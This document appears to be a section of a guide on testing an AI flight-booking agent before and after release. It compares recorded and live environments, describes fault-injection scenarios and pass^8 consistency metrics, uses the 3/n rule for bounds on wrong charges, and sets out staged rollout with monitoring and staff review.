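A test's assumptions about the environment can become outdated, just as an agent's memory can. If an airline renames its "price" field but the simulated booking service keeps the old name, the agent will keep passing a test that no longer matches the real service.

Tests can also be wrong from the start. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Accuracy was considerably higher on the 26 sound tasks. The models also seemed less overconfident, because correct answers were no longer marked wrong. Later versions of the airline and shop tasks contain corrections, according to *SEATauBench*, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

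Models may also have seen a public test during training. Raj and colleagues cite success rates of about 77% on the programming test SWE-bench in February 2026 and 36% on a version that receives new tasks continuously. The new tasks may be harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

A recorded environment, which replays stored replies or simulates the service, stays the same but gradually becomes less realistic. Testing in a live environment avoids this, but the environment can change between runs.

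| | Recorded environment | Live environment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two versions of an agent | Both face identical conditions | A fare may change between the two runs |
| Detecting a change at the airline | Only after someone updates the recording | At the next run |
| Testing rare events | The harness can trigger a lost reply or a withdrawn approval at any moment | The company may wait months for one |
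| Risk | No effects outside the test | Real charges and bookings |

A company needs both recorded and live tests. It can compare versions of the agent in the recorded environment and run a few live tests each day, using its own bookings and a small spending limit. When a live reply no longer matches the recording, a developer should add the new reply to the test and keep the old one if any service still uses it. The developer should then rerun the current agent on the revised test, because otherwise a change in the score could come from the test instead of the agent.

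Scripted changes let experimenters vary an agent's environment and repeat the same variation exactly, as ComplexMCP does with seeds and EvoArena does with successive versions. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, in which a program can rename fields, reorder replies and inject faults. They also recommend repeating the same tests over time to see whether reliability has declined.

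### Testing the flight agent before release

The travel company starts by fixing its scenarios and success conditions, before it sees any results. It collects 30 varied flight-change requests, including some with two passengers or a nearly full flight. It runs each one under ten conditions, which cover all four kinds of change. For the customer with the 80-euro fare and the 100-euro limit, they look like this:

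| Condition | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | New flight booked, one charge of 80 euros |
| The customer words the request differently | The same |
| The fare rises to 95 euros after approval | New flight booked, one charge of 95 euros |
| The fare rises to 130 euros after approval | No charge, and a question to the customer |
| Another passenger takes seat 14C | New flight booked with a different seat |
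| The agent reads the seat map again after reserving 14C | No second reservation |
| The "price" field becomes "base_price" and "taxes" | No payment until the harness has confirmed the total |
| The reply to the payment request gets lost | One charge, even after a restart |
| The booking tool reports success but changes nothing | No confirmation until the airline's record is correct |
| The customer withdraws before payment | No charge, and the old flight kept |

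Stopping is the right result in some of these conditions, so a completion rate alone would count correct stops as failures. The company counts correct completions, correct stops, unnecessary stops and harmful actions separately. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates its response, as in *Gaia2*.

Thirty requests under ten conditions make 300 scenarios. If each scenario is run eight times, pass^8 is the share of scenarios in which all eight runs give the correct result. The company might require a pass^8 of at least 90% and no unapproved or duplicate charges in any of the 2,400 runs. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use.

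If all 2,400 runs are free of wrong charges, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.13% on the rate of wrong charges for this mix of scenarios. But an agent that fails in one kind of situation tends to fail there repeatedly, and the test may not include that situation. Counting the 300 different scenarios instead of the runs gives a safer limit of 1% for new requests. Even this may be too low, because the scenarios are based on only 30 original requests.

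Next, the company compares the new version with the current one on the same scenarios. Suppose the new version gets all eight runs right in 15 scenarios where the old one failed at least once, but fails at least once in 9 where the old one was always right. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 31% of the time, so the company can't conclude that the new version is better. It should read the logs of the new failures whatever the overall score, since one of them might be a duplicate charge.

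### Releasing in stages

The test can't include everything that real customers do, so the company lets the agent handle a limited number of cases first. At 10,000 flight changes a month, the stages might be:

| Stage | Flight changes | Limit on the rate of wrong charges if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check every case before payment | 300 | 1% |
| The agent works alone for one customer in ten | 1,000 | 0.3% |
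| The agent works alone for half the customers | 3,000 | 0.1% |

These stages take about seven weeks. In the first stage, staff should record every wrong payment the agent proposed, even though they prevented it. The more the agent does alone, the more evidence there should be that it is reliable. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant when someone reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

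During each stage and after full release, the harness compares every charge with the customer's approval and every booking with the task contract. It also tracks how often tools fail, how often it blocks a call, and how often the agent hands a case to staff. A sudden rise in any of these rates can reveal a change at the airline before a customer complains. Staff should also review a random sample of apparently successful runs, because the automatic checks miss some failures.

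The 3/n rule also shows how quickly monitoring can detect a problem. If an update raises the failure rate to p and the checks detect every failure, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one within about 3/p runs. At full volume, that means 150 runs, or less than half a day, for a 2% failure rate, and 3,000 runs, or about nine days, for a 0.1% rate. The company should decide in advance how to respond to each signal. For example, it could stop all payments and restore the agent's earlier version after one unapproved charge, and start a review if handovers gradually rise.

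### Testing again after a change

A new model, prompt or tool can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, as the differences between model versions in Vending-Bench suggest. The company should use a fixed model version where the provider allows it, and repeat the full test before switching. After a small prompt change, it can start with the scenarios most likely to be affected, but it should still run every scenario that involves payments before release.

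The airline can change its service without the travel company changing anything, so the company should also repeat the test on a schedule, perhaps once a month. It should turn any failure in live use into a new scenario, with the original request and the sequence of events that led to the failure.

Clean runs of the old version don't count fully towards the new one. If the company switches models after 3,000 flight changes without a wrong charge, it no longer has direct evidence that the rate of wrong charges is below 0.1%. It has to start counting again, with staff checking the first cases. The 100-euro limit in the payment account still applies, because it doesn't depend on the model.
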